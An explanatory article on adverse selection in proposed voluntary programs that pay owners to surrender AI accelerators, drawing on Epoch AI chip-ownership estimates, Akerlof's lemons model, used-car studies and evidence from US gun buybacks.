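# Adverse selection in voluntary AI chip surrender programs

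## What a chip surrender program is and whose chips it would collect

In an AI chip surrender program, owners of AI accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run AI models, hand them to an authority for destruction or custody, usually in return for payment. Such programs appear in proposals to halt or limit the development of the most capable AI systems. Only a few companies in the world can make accelerators, so a government could, in principle, stop new ones from reaching the market fairly easily. Stopping production would not remove the millions already in data centers, and a surrender program is one way to collect those.

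As of December 2026, no government or international body has paid owners to give up AI chips, and the written proposals contain little detail about prices. Evidence on how owners would respond therefore has to come from gun buybacks, car scrappage schemes, the market in used accelerators, and economic theory. The main worry is that owners who can choose which chips to hand in will give up their worst ones and keep the good ones.

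### Accelerators and how to count them

Training an AI model, or running it afterward (called inference), consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. An ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time, while an AI accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these multiplications side by side. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known accelerators, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also lists Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, and most public figures on accelerators come from it. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of them.

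A generation is a group of chips from the same design family and period. Among Nvidia's data-center chips, the A100 came out in 2020, followed by the H100 and then the B200. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, largely displaced the H100 and its close relative the H200 during 2025, and a newer Blackwell model, the B300, came to account for most of the computing capacity that Nvidia sells. Epoch AI reported in the autumn of 2026 that Nvidia had begun shipping the next generation, Rubin. Chips last for several years, and many that Nvidia and others sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use.

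Chip generations differ so much in speed that a count of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Researchers therefore use the H100-equivalent, a unit equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's production data, 147,645 of the older A100s amount to only 46,554 H100-equivalents, or a little under a third of an H100 each.

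The definition of the unit varies slightly between authors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set it at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The difference rarely matters, because halving the length of the numbers usually about doubles a chip's speed, so the ratio between two chips stays roughly the same.

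A more serious weakness is that the unit is based only on specifications. An accelerator's performance in practice also depends on its memory, the speed of the links between chips, and the quality of the software. Epoch AI has recently tried to measure some of this for inference with an index that includes memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while capacity in plain 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore probably understate the newest chips' advantage over older ones for that kind of work.

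### Who has proposed collecting chips

AI safety researcher David Krueger made the most direct suggestion in April 2026. He wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under a verifiable international commitment. Companies would receive compensation through government buyouts. People who hand over chips that the authorities have not accounted for would be paid separately through buybacks, "perhaps with a big mark-up". Krueger gives few other details about the buybacks. He does not say what price the mark-up would be added to, or whether a ten-year-old card would earn as much as a new one. He argues that most chips are in data centers, which are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling, and that getting rid of the chips becomes harder every year as more of them spread.

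Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, relies on custody and inspection. Each country would have 120 days to locate its chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring them into facilities that it declares to an international technical body. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands, under monitoring. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

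Payment is only a minor part of the draft treaty. In their commentary, the researchers suggest that the United States could use the Constitution's Takings Clause, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. Owners would be paid but could not refuse to take part. The researchers also consider voluntary participation but reject it because some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back.

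A third proposal is to recall existing chips and retrofit them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses fitting accelerators with a tamper-resistant extra processor that can make checkable statements about what the main chip has done, or block what the rules forbid. Even if every new chip had one, anyone who wanted to break the rules could still use older chips without it. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect "some form of 'census'" of existing chips, drawing on manufacturers' records and any government registries, after which authorities could recall some fraction of the chips and add the processor. The owner would presumably get the chip back. Aarne and Petrie don't specify a payment for the recall, and they hope for "some fraction" without saying which fraction would be handed in.

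Only Krueger's buyback is plainly a voluntary sale. The other two proposals are relevant because they deal with the same chips, and because a government adopting either might well add payment to make it easier to accept.

### Who holds the existing stock

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in TPUs of its own design. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its ownership estimates on chip vendors' revenue, and assigns chips to buyers using company disclosures,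 analysts' estimates and capital spending figures.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to ask how much hardware could escape an international agreement. They give a world total of 20.2 million "chips", of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a specific company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown.

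The word "chips" is almost certainly a mistake for "H100-equivalents." Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the total only if the total is about 20 million in the same unit, and 1.12 million out of 20.2 million matches Epoch AI's share for China. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), an essay Epoch AI published in May, also puts the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The number of physical chips is different, and it matters for a program that pays per chip.

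Combining Epoch AI's shares with the split in Koopmanschap and Barten gives a rough picture of the stock at the end of 2025:

| Holder | Million H100-equivalents | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.3 | 46% |
| Other companies that Epoch AI tracks by name | 1.4 | 7% |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.1 | 6% |
| All other owners, known and unknown | 3.4 | 17% |

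The 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the last row are not all hidden. Epoch AI says their owners include smaller cloud companies that rent out AI hardware, government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that prefer to own their machines, and public research laboratories. Most of these owners could be found by asking them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they offer as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This estimate is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, and the correction removed around a million H100-equivalents, about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten guess would remain unaccounted for.

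Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's announcement of the ownership data cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Some of these chips probably appear in the sales figures as ordinary purchases by companies in other countries.

The totals are also out of date, because the ownership shares stop at the end of 2025. If the stock has grown at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, it will pass 50 million H100-equivalents around the end of this year. Epoch AI's sales data start only in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2023 or 2024 for other makers, so they omit A100s from 2020 and 2021. This hardly affects the total, but it leaves out some of the oldest chips that owners might want to get rid of.

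Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is or who depends on it. Public knowledge of chip locations has improved fast. Koopmanschap and Barten could cite sites holding 15% of the world's capacity, and by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer covered an estimated 44%, at 86 sites. The companies best known for AI models often rent the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both own very little of that hardware. An authority that wanted those chips would have to make its offer to Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon or Google.

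### What a program might be for

The proposals have different aims in view, and a chip that counts toward one of them may count for nothing toward another.

Some advocates want to reduce the world's total computing capacity. Scher and colleagues propose a milder plan, but they explain the appeal of this one. If governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. A surrender program with this goal would be judged by the share of the world's H100-equivalents it removed. On the figures above, collecting every chip in the "other owners" row would still leave more than four-fifths of the stock in place, so the program can succeed only if its offer attracts the hyperscalers. It would also have to remove chips faster than manufacturers make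 them. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. Without a halt to manufacturing, the program would need to collect that many every three months just to offset one product line.

Krueger's buyback targets a different set of chips, those that nobody monitors. The hyperscalers' enormous holdings hardly matter here, since everyone knows roughly where they are. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock. Paying for chips might help because physical searches work badly on small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can pick out a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling plant, while one of 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. The buyback succeeds if it reduces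 the number of unmonitored chips, but the authority may not be able to identify the relevant sellers in advance. Some of them will have broken export laws to get the chips, which gives them a reason to stay away whatever the price.

A program can also make it easier to count the chips that remain. Aarne and Petrie's census has this purpose, and a surrender program could contribute to it, because each chip that arrives with its model and serial number is one fewer to look for. Collecting broken chips would help too, because Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, so the public figures don't distinguish a chip that its owner scrapped in 2024 from one that its owner hid in a warehouse. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would count a defective or surplus chip as working until the technical body had certified its destruction, and would prohibit destroying chips without oversight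 or salvaging their parts without permission.

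## Adverse selection and how it applies to chip surrender

Adverse selection occurs when the people who accept an offer tend to bring what is worth least to the party making it, as when owners who can choose which chips to surrender hand in their worst ones. The term comes from insurance. People know more about their own health than an insurer does, so a policy with a single premium appeals most to those who expect to fall ill. If the insurer raises the premium to cover their claims, the healthiest customers leave first. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that the same thing can happen when people sell goods, and that it can stop trade altogether.

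### Akerlof's used cars

Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is a good one or a "lemon", a car that keeps breaking down. Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons of the same kind sell at the same price. Owners of lemons are happy to sell at that price, but owners of good cars do better to keep them, so lemons make up a growing share of the cars on sale. Buyers come to expect this and offer less, which drives out the next-best cars.

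In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, owners offer only cars of quality p or less, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. A buyer values the average car on offer at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. This holds at every price up to 2, and above 2 all the cars are on offer but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody buys a car. The market fails because owners know more than buyers. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would value any car at the average, 1, buyers would value it at 1.5, and cars would sell at a price in between.

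The collapse also depends on how much more buyers value the cars than owners do. The average car on offer is worth half its price to its owner, so if buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, they would gain on average and the market would survive. A government that sees advanced AI as a serious danger might easily value getting rid of a chip at more than twice what the chip is worth to its owner.

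### When an owner gives up a chip

An owner surrenders a chip when the payment is at least its reservation value, the lowest payment that owner would accept for that chip. The reservation value is roughly what someone else would pay for the chip today or what it would earn over the rest of its life after power, cooling and upkeep costs, whichever is larger.

Both amounts change with the market. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that once the electricity and cooling for an old chip cost more than its output sells for, the chip's remaining value approaches zero, whatever its book value. But an owner who can resell the chip won't accept less than the resale price from the government, and there are now more places to resell. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes a marketplace that opened in July, with requests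 for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips.

Suppose a program covers a single model of chip, worth $20,000 in perfect condition. Condition is spread evenly from 0 (dead) to 1 (perfect), and value is proportional to it. Only owners know the condition of their chips. If the authority pays $10,000 per chip, owners keep every chip in better than half condition and hand in the rest. The surrendered chips have an average condition of 0.25 and are worth $5,000 each on average, so the authority pays twice what they are worth. If there are 1,000 chips in total, it gets 500 of them, with a quarter of the total value.

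A higher payment brings in better chips, but at any payment up to the full value, the surrendered chips are worth on average half the payment. At $20,000, owners surrender every chip, and the authority spends $20 million on chips worth $10 million to their owners.

### Why the scheme need not collapse

In Akerlof's used-car market, buyers don't buy when the average car is worth less to them than its price. A government that wants chips destroyed has no use for them, and it can accept paying $10,000 for a chip worth $5,000 to its owner. It can also announce a price and keep to it, so the spiral of falling prices and quality never starts. The program still runs, but it costs more than it should and collects a poor selection of chips.

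The US government faced a similar problem in the 2008 financial crisis, when the Treasury proposed to spend $700 billion on mortgage-related securities, some nearly worthless and others still valuable. Ausubel and Cramton (2008), in *Auction Design Critical for Rescue Plan*, warned against buying them all in a single auction in which the price falls until supply matches the amount the Treasury wants. If the price settled at 30 cents per dollar of face value, banks would sell everything worth less than 30 cents, and the Treasury would get "the worst of the worst". Those securities might be worth 15 cents on average, so the Treasury would pay twice their value, as in the chip example. Ausubel and Cramton proposed a separate auction for each security, with the Treasury buying only about half of each so that holders would have to compete to sell.

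*Overcoming Adverse Selection* (Tirole, 2011) models how a government should intervene in a market like this. Under the best policy in the model, the government buys the weakest assets and overpays, losing money on every type of asset holder it finances. Buying every asset is possible but always costs too much. The purchases are meant to remove the weakest assets so that private investors will trust the rest and start trading again. A chip program has a different aim. If it took the weakest chips and left the strongest in use, it would have removed the wrong chips, unless it had some reason to want the weak ones.

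Tirole also found that the offer can raise the price sellers hold out for. Owners expect the remaining assets to sell for more once the government has removed the worst, so they wait unless the offer is generous. Something similar would probably happen with chips if governments stopped production and bought up old chips at the same time. Every chip surrendered would make the remaining ones scarcer, and owners might hold out for higher prices while the program was running.

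### Four ways to end up with poor chips

A program can collect mostly poor chips for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

#### Hidden quality

Chip surrender fits Akerlof's case when the owner knows about a fault and the authority doesn't. Accelerators have histories that are hard to see from outside. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of error logs from 1,168 Nvidia GPUs in Delta, a system at the University of Illinois, in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. Delta's engineers watch for GPUs that have run out of spare memory rows to replace faulty ones, and swap out those that fail this way repeatedly. An operator with such logs knows which of its A100s to give up first, while a short test at a collection point might miss an intermittent fault. Wear also varies. According to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand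 for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), some H100s and A100s in China have run around the clock for years and fail more often as a result. Industry sources said a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

It is less clear how much hidden faults matter in practice. The best evidence comes from used cars and is fairly weak. Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, studied an American auction where dealers had about a minute and a half to look at each car. He compared sellers who dealt only in used cars with sellers who also dealt in new ones. The new-car dealers sent many of their trade-ins to auction simply because the cars didn't suit their lots. In his survey, they reported selling an average of 55% of their 1984-model trade-ins wholesale, against 28% for the used-car dealers. The new-car dealers should therefore have offered a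 better mix of cars, and buyers worried about lemons should have paid them more for similar-looking cars.

Genesove studied prices for 893 cars from the summer of 1989 and found a clear premium only for 1984 models, the oldest in his sample. The premium was 17%, or 14% after controlling for whether a car had had a single owner. Cars from 1985 should also have carried a premium but showed no significant one. A joint test of both years gave a p-value of 0.11, so a result at least that strong would occur about one time in nine even without adverse selection. Genesove concluded that there was "weak evidence for adverse selection".

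Later studies found somewhat more adverse selection. Emons and Sheldon (2002), in *The Market for Used Cars*, used data from mandatory safety inspections of 1985 cars in the Swiss canton of Basel-City. Cars that private owners sold were 27% more likely to have a defect than a randomly chosen car with the same characteristics, while cars from dealers were 10% less likely, probably because dealers repaired them first. Emons and Sheldon judged the problem real but not widespread. Peterson and Schneider (2014), in *Adverse selection in the used‐car market*, found adverse selection in parts whose condition is hard for buyers to judge, such as engines and transmissions, but not in the body, which anyone can inspect.

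These results suggest that hidden faults alone wouldn't ruin a chip program. Most working chips of one model perform alike, so the $20,000 example, which assumes an even spread of conditions, is much harsher than reality. But car auctions have arbitrators and regular sellers with reputations to protect, and a one-off government purchase might have neither. None of these studies shows what happens when a buyer offers the same price for a new car and a wreck.

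#### Visible quality that a flat price ignores

A flat price is the same payment for every chip, whatever its model or condition. The authority therefore receives the least valuable chips even if nobody hides anything, since it pays the same for an A100 as for a B200 despite being able to tell them apart. Akerlof compared the market for bad used cars, or lemons, to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. He noted that with coins, unlike used cars, both sides can presumably tell good from bad, and the bad coins drive out the good because the exchange rate treats them as equal. A flat price for accelerators is closer to the case of coins, since both sides can see which chip is being surrendered. Genesove counts better information on one side among the conditions for adverse selection in Akerlof's sense, so strictly the term may not fit here.

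#### Selection among owners

Two owners of the same chip in the same condition can have very different reservation values. A cloud company with customers waiting may refuse $20,000 for an H100, while a university whose grant has run out would sell one for $10,000. In *Effects of Scrappage Subsidies in the Presence of Asymmetric Information*, Mazumder and Wu make this point about programs that pay people to scrap old cars. A car's value to its owner depends on its quality and on how much the owner cares about quality. When the used-car market has lemons in it, low-quality cars often end up with owners who care a lot about quality. In their model, the government then has to pay more to get the polluting cars off the road.

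Selection among chip owners could help or hurt a surrender program. A company that is closing down might hand over many good H100s, while someone with a hidden cluster doesn't take part. The program could therefore collect good chips from owners who never posed much of a risk.

#### Moral hazard

With hidden quality, visible quality and selection among owners, the offer affects which chips are surrendered but not their condition. Moral hazard occurs when the offer changes how owners behave, because someone else now bears part of the cost. Owners might stop maintaining chips they plan to surrender, strip out useful parts, or deliberately run a chip until it fails. Similarly, in Tirole's model, the prospect of a government purchase always weakens the incentive to create good assets.

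One Chinese firm charges $1,400 to $2,800 to repair a GPU, according to the BNN Bloomberg article. An owner might pay that to fix a failed A100 that would be worth $4,000 in working order. If a program paid $6,000 for any chip, working or not, nobody would bother with the repair. This matters little for that A100, since its owner would have surrendered it for $6,000 even after repairing it. Stripping parts is worse, because the authority pays for an empty shell while the parts keep other machines running.

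### A flat price on an example fleet

The example below shows what a flat price does when chip models differ. It uses a hypothetical owner with 1,000 chips and made-up numbers. Capacity is in H100-equivalents.

| Chips in the example fleet | Number | Reservation value of each | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead chips | 100 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| A100 | 300 | $4,000 | 0.3 | 90 |
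| H100 | 400 | $15,000 | 1.0 | 400 |
| B200 | 200 | $35,000 | 2.3 | 460 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 950 |

Suppose the authority offers a flat $6,000 per chip. The owner hands in the dead chips and the A100s and keeps everything else. The authority can report that it has collected 40% of the fleet, but it has removed only 9.5% of the capacity. It has spent $2.4 million, a quarter of it on chips that didn't work. The 400 chips were worth $1.2 million to the owner, who therefore makes a $1.2 million profit. The average capacity of the chips in the fleet rises from 0.95 to 1.43 H100-equivalents.

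| Flat payment | Chips surrendered | Share of capacity | Total cost | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 400 | 9.5% | $1.6 million | about $17,800 |
| $6,000 | 400 | 9.5% | $2.4 million | about $26,700 |
| $15,000 | 800 | 51.6% | $12 million | about $24,500 |
| $35,000 | 1,000 | 100% | $35 million | about $36,800 |

The results change in jumps because the owner surrenders either all the chips of a model or none. Any price from $4,000 to $14,999 collects the same 400 chips, so the authority wastes whatever it pays above $4,000 unless it raises the price to $15,000. At that price the owner also surrenders the H100s, and the program removes just over half the capacity.

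A flat price of $35,000 per chip buys every chip for $35 million, but the owner would have accepted $14.2 million if the authority had paid each chip's reservation value. Raising the price from $15,000 to $35,000 costs another $23 million, of which only $7 million pays for the B200s. The other $16 million is extra money for 800 chips that the owner would have surrendered at the lower price. A flat price can remove every chip if the budget is large enough, but it is unclear whether any government would pay two and a half times what the chips are worth to their owners.

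### The argument in four premises

The case against voluntary surrender programs can be set out as an argument:

1. Owners choose which of their chips to surrender.
2. The payment does not track what the program wants removed.
3. The chips the program most wants are the ones that owners value most.
4. What matters is the chips that stay behind.

If these premises hold, a voluntary program spends its money on the chips that matter least and does little to solve the problem it was meant to address. The example fleet at $6,000 satisfies the first three premises by construction. Real programs might not, and each premise is open to an obvious objection.

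Governments might prevent adverse selection by not letting owners choose which chips to surrender. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, a company that has to move a whole cluster into a declared facility can't hold back its B200s. This could work for chips the authorities know about. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), which builds on that treaty, warns that other chips could escape it, including smuggled chips, chips that states stockpile in anticipation of a ban, and chips in sensitive military data centers. Their holders would still decide what, if anything, to give up. Owners can also keep some choice under compulsion, for example if each must surrender 30% of its chips but can pick which ones.

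Payments could roughly match what the program wants. An accelerator's model is easy to identify, so the authority could publish a price schedule that pays more for a B200 than for an A100 and little or nothing for a dead chip. If so, the premise applies to badly designed offers more than to voluntary programs in general. Hidden faults would remain, but a schedule would deal with most of the damage in the example fleet. It works less well for a buyback aimed at unmonitored chips. A schedule based on model and condition pays the same for identical H100s from a declared data center and a hidden one, although removing the hidden one is worth far more to the program.

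The chips that owners value most aren't necessarily the ones a program most wants. Mazumder and Wu point out that a car scrappage program with a fixed payment cleans the air only if the cars that owners value least are also the ones that pollute most. A chip program that aims to collect computing capacity instead benefits from a weak link between a chip's value to its owner and its capacity, and the link may be weak. The electricity argument from Princeton CITP implies that an H100 could lose most of its value to its owner as more efficient chips arrive, although it still performs as many operations per second as when new. If the H100s in the example fleet were worth $6,000 instead of $15,000, the flat $6,000 offer would collect 800 chips and 52% of the capacity for $4.8 million. Whether this is realistic depends on resale and rental prices, and the demand for used H100s that SiliconANGLE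 describes suggests that their owners have better options for now.

Barnett supports the last premise, that the chips left behind are what matter, and, like Scher and colleagues, worries more about the absolute number of untracked chips than about their share of the stock. But if the example fleet's remaining 860 H100-equivalents are tracked, in a data center with inspectors and monitoring equipment, leaving them there may do little harm. Barnett's version of the plan would let monitored chips keep running existing AI models. Old chips may also matter more than their share of capacity suggests. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. If a dangerous model were already in circulation, surrendering a few A100s could help, provided that their owners would otherwise have kept them running.

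## Which guns people handed in at gun buybacks

The worry that owners would surrender their worst chips comes largely from gun buybacks in American cities. At a buyback, the police or a community group pay people who turn in firearms, usually over a day or a few weeks, and then destroy the guns. Taking part is voluntary, and the police generally promise to ask no questions. Baltimore held the first one in 1974, paid $50 for any gun, and collected about 13,500. Federal officials declined to fund more, partly because people would buy guns for less than $50 and sell them to the police.

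In *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*, Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021) counted 339 buybacks in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015. Half of them collected 157 guns or fewer. Cities typically paid between $25 and $450 per gun, while even a used gun can cost more than $500. The paper opens with law professor Eugene Volokh's prediction that criminals will either stay away or hand in broken-down guns and spend the money on new ones. Research on buybacks often treats these two problems as one, but a chip program would need one remedy if the owners it most needs to reach stay away and another if participants hand in only their worst chips.

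### The guns

Callahan, Rivara and Koepsell (1994), in *Money for Guns*, published the first evaluation of a buyback, which Seattle held in September 1992. Civic leaders and local businesses had raised the money after a weekend of shootings in which two teenagers died. Each participant received a $50 voucher, however many guns they brought. The police collected 1,772 guns, 93% of them handguns. (The paper's abstract gives 1,172, which must be a misprint, because participants cashed 1,624 vouchers.)

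The first 915 participants received a questionnaire, and 500 returned it. Of these, 83% said their gun worked and 14% didn't know, which leaves about 3% who knew they had handed in a broken one. Two-thirds had owned the gun for more than five years, and 73% said they took part because it was a safe way to get rid of a gun they no longer wanted. Fifteen percent of the guns had originally cost more than $100, at least twice the value of the voucher. Most of these people seem to have been getting rid of working guns they had no use for, and the money was often secondary.

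The best-known figure on broken guns comes from a much smaller program, a 1993 gun exchange in Sacramento. Romero, Wintemute and Vernick (1998), in *Characteristics of a Gun Exchange Program, and an Assessment of Potential Benefits*, surveyed participants who had handed in 141 firearms, 72% of them handguns, and 23% of respondents said their guns didn't work. Ferrazares and colleagues cite only this survey when they write that about 25% of buyback participants report handing in guns in poor working order. The worst result on record may be from a Los Angeles program that offered tickets to concerts and sports events the same year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fight Against Crime*, one collection point in a housing project received 23 guns in four days, most of them antique, rusted or inoperable.

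Whether a gun works is weak evidence of whether anyone would use it in a crime. *Missing the target* (Kuhn, Nie and colleagues, 2002) compared handguns from buybacks in Milwaukee County between 1994 and 1996 with handguns from homicides and suicides in Milwaukee between 1994 and 1997.

| | Buyback handguns | Homicide handguns | Suicide handguns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number compared | 941 | 369 | 125 |
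| Semiautomatic pistols | one third | two thirds | 40% |
| Small caliber | over 75% | 24% | 32% |

Two manufacturers made 30% of the buyback handguns but only 5% of those from the deaths. Companies that had since gone out of business made 15% of the buyback guns and 7% of the guns from the deaths, which suggests that the buyback guns were older. The difference in the share of pistols between the buyback and suicide guns was not statistically significant, so the mismatch was greatest for homicide.

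The mix has changed little since. Philadelphia spent $93,350, or about $88 per gun, on 34 buybacks between 2019 and 2021. They brought in 502 revolvers, 270 semiautomatic handguns, 152 rifles, 134 shotguns and one AR-15 (Ratcliffe and Huffer, *Quasi-experimental study finding no localised gun crime or call reduction*, 2023). About 35% of the handguns were semiautomatic, almost exactly the Milwaukee share from 25 years earlier. Some buybacks also collect more dangerous weapons. One in Stockton, California, brought in sawed-off shotguns and at least one assault rifle, according to Stocktonia's *Ghost guns, TEC-9-style pistol among 113 firearms turned in* (2025).

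The Milwaukee comparison is the strongest of these, but it doesn't show that people kept their best guns, because Kuhn and colleagues compared surrendered guns with guns that had killed someone, not with the other guns participants had at home. In Seattle, 66% of participants kept other guns, and ten of them had more than 20, but the questionnaire asked only how many guns they owned. In the Sacramento survey, handgun ownership among participants fell from 79% to 32%, so more than half of those who had owned a handgun no longer did. This suggests that they weren't keeping their handguns and handing in old hunting rifles.

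### The people

The evidence that buybacks attract the wrong people is better. The Los Angeles Times' *First Day of Guns for Tickets Swap Doesn't Draw a Blank* quotes a police officer waiting at a Los Angeles church as saying, "The wrong people are turning in their guns." Survey respondents in Seattle were 51 on average. In Sacramento, 40% were over 55 and none was under 25. Ferrazares and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Violano and colleagues in which the typical participant was a white man over 55 who lived outside the city and had an above-average income.

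Buybacks try to attract owners of illegal guns by offering anonymity. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) call these owners the programs' most valued targets and argue that they would be less likely to take part without anonymity. Anonymity may not be enough. Seattle's police checked the serial numbers of the guns they collected against a national database and found theft reports for only 33 of them (1.8%).

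Whether these are the wrong people depends on the program's purpose. Older owners are unlikely to commit street robberies, but their guns can still do harm at home. In Seattle, 21% of respondents gave up a gun because they feared someone in their household might get hurt. Callahan and colleagues note that theft from homes is an important source of guns for criminals, and a gun that a retired person hands in can no longer be stolen. Ratcliffe and Huffer cite research in which participants resembled the people most at risk of suicide, though not those most at risk of committing homicide. Buybacks might therefore reach roughly the right people to prevent suicides, even if they don't reach the right people to prevent shootings.

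### Boston changes the rules

Two Boston buybacks, held 13 years apart under different rules, are the best evidence that a program's design can change what people hand in. The 1993 program accepted any kind of weapon. Only about half of the guns it collected were handguns, according to Route Fifty's *Could a National Buy Back Program Reduce Gun Violence in America?* (2019).

For the 2006 program, "Aim for Peace", the city paid much more and tried to control who came. It offered a $200 Target gift card and promised that nobody would be charged with illegal possession when turning in a gun (Boston Police Department, 2006). Participants had to prove that they lived in Boston, which kept out collectors from the suburbs. The city put its drop-off points and advertising in high-crime neighborhoods.

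The main study of the Boston program is Braga and Wintemute (2013). According to Ferrazares and colleagues' summary of it, the 2006 buyback collected 1,019 firearms, all of them handguns, though the Boston Police Department's *Gun Buyback Exceeding All Expectations* (2006) mentions a Ruger rifle turned in on the second day. Even so, handguns had gone from about half of the total to nearly all of it. According to The Trace (2023), a news organization that covers gun violence, the study concluded that cities can tailor buybacks to collect guns closer to the profile of crime guns.

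Boston's mayor said the guns were exactly the kind the city had wanted, and the acting police commissioner mentioned high-caliber .44s and .45s. The Phoenix, a Boston weekly newspaper, obtained the city's inventory. According to its article *Guns of Boston* (2006), only 26 of the 1,027 weapons were .44 or .45 caliber, and another 25 were 9mm semiautomatics, which are among the most common guns in shootings. Together these made up 5% of the total. Of the handguns, 43% were small-caliber, many of them worth far less than $200. That share may still be better than Milwaukee's 75%, although the two counts may not define "small caliber" in the same way.

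These results fit the theory of flat prices quite closely. Officials could tell handguns from rifles and Boston residents from suburban ones, and they got the type of gun and the residents they asked for. But they paid $200 for any handgun, so people brought the ones worth less than $200. Some later programs also vary the payment within a type. New York's 2023 program offered hundreds of dollars for a working assault rifle and as little as $25 for a gun that didn't fire, and New Zealand published a full price list.

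Boston changed the payment, the residency rule, the locations and the advertising all at once, so nobody can say which change mattered most. Shootings fell 30% in the four years after the 2006 buyback, but the city was also running a broader campaign against gun violence, and Braga and Wintemute could not separate the effects of the two.

A program that relies on unwanted guns may also run out of them. A later Boston program collected 410 guns in 2014 and one in roughly the first seven months of 2015, according to *Boston's Heralded "Buyback" Yields A Net Total Of ... One Gun* (2015). The article appeared in America's 1st Freedom, a magazine of the National Rifle Association, which opposes buybacks, and a single bad year could have other causes.

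### Why the effect on crime is hard to see

If buybacks mostly collect harmless guns, they shouldn't reduce crime much, and researchers have not found that they do. In the largest study, Ferrazares and colleagues compared gun crime before and after 94 buybacks in 43 cities with the trend over the same period in cities that had not held one, and found no reduction. In the 2025 journal version, Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson rule out a fall of more than 1.2% in the following year, with 95% confidence. Gun deaths did not fall either. The working paper also includes a separate analysis of 37 cities, each compared with a weighted combination of similar cities without buybacks. Gun crime was significantly lower afterward in four of the 37 and significantly higher in 12, and bigger buybacks did no better than small ones.

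The working paper also reports a rise in gun crime of about 7% in the first two months after a buyback. The researchers suggest that criminals may have felt safer once other people had given up their guns. The finding probably deserves little weight, because the rise amounts to two extra gun crimes at most and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15) under a stricter test.

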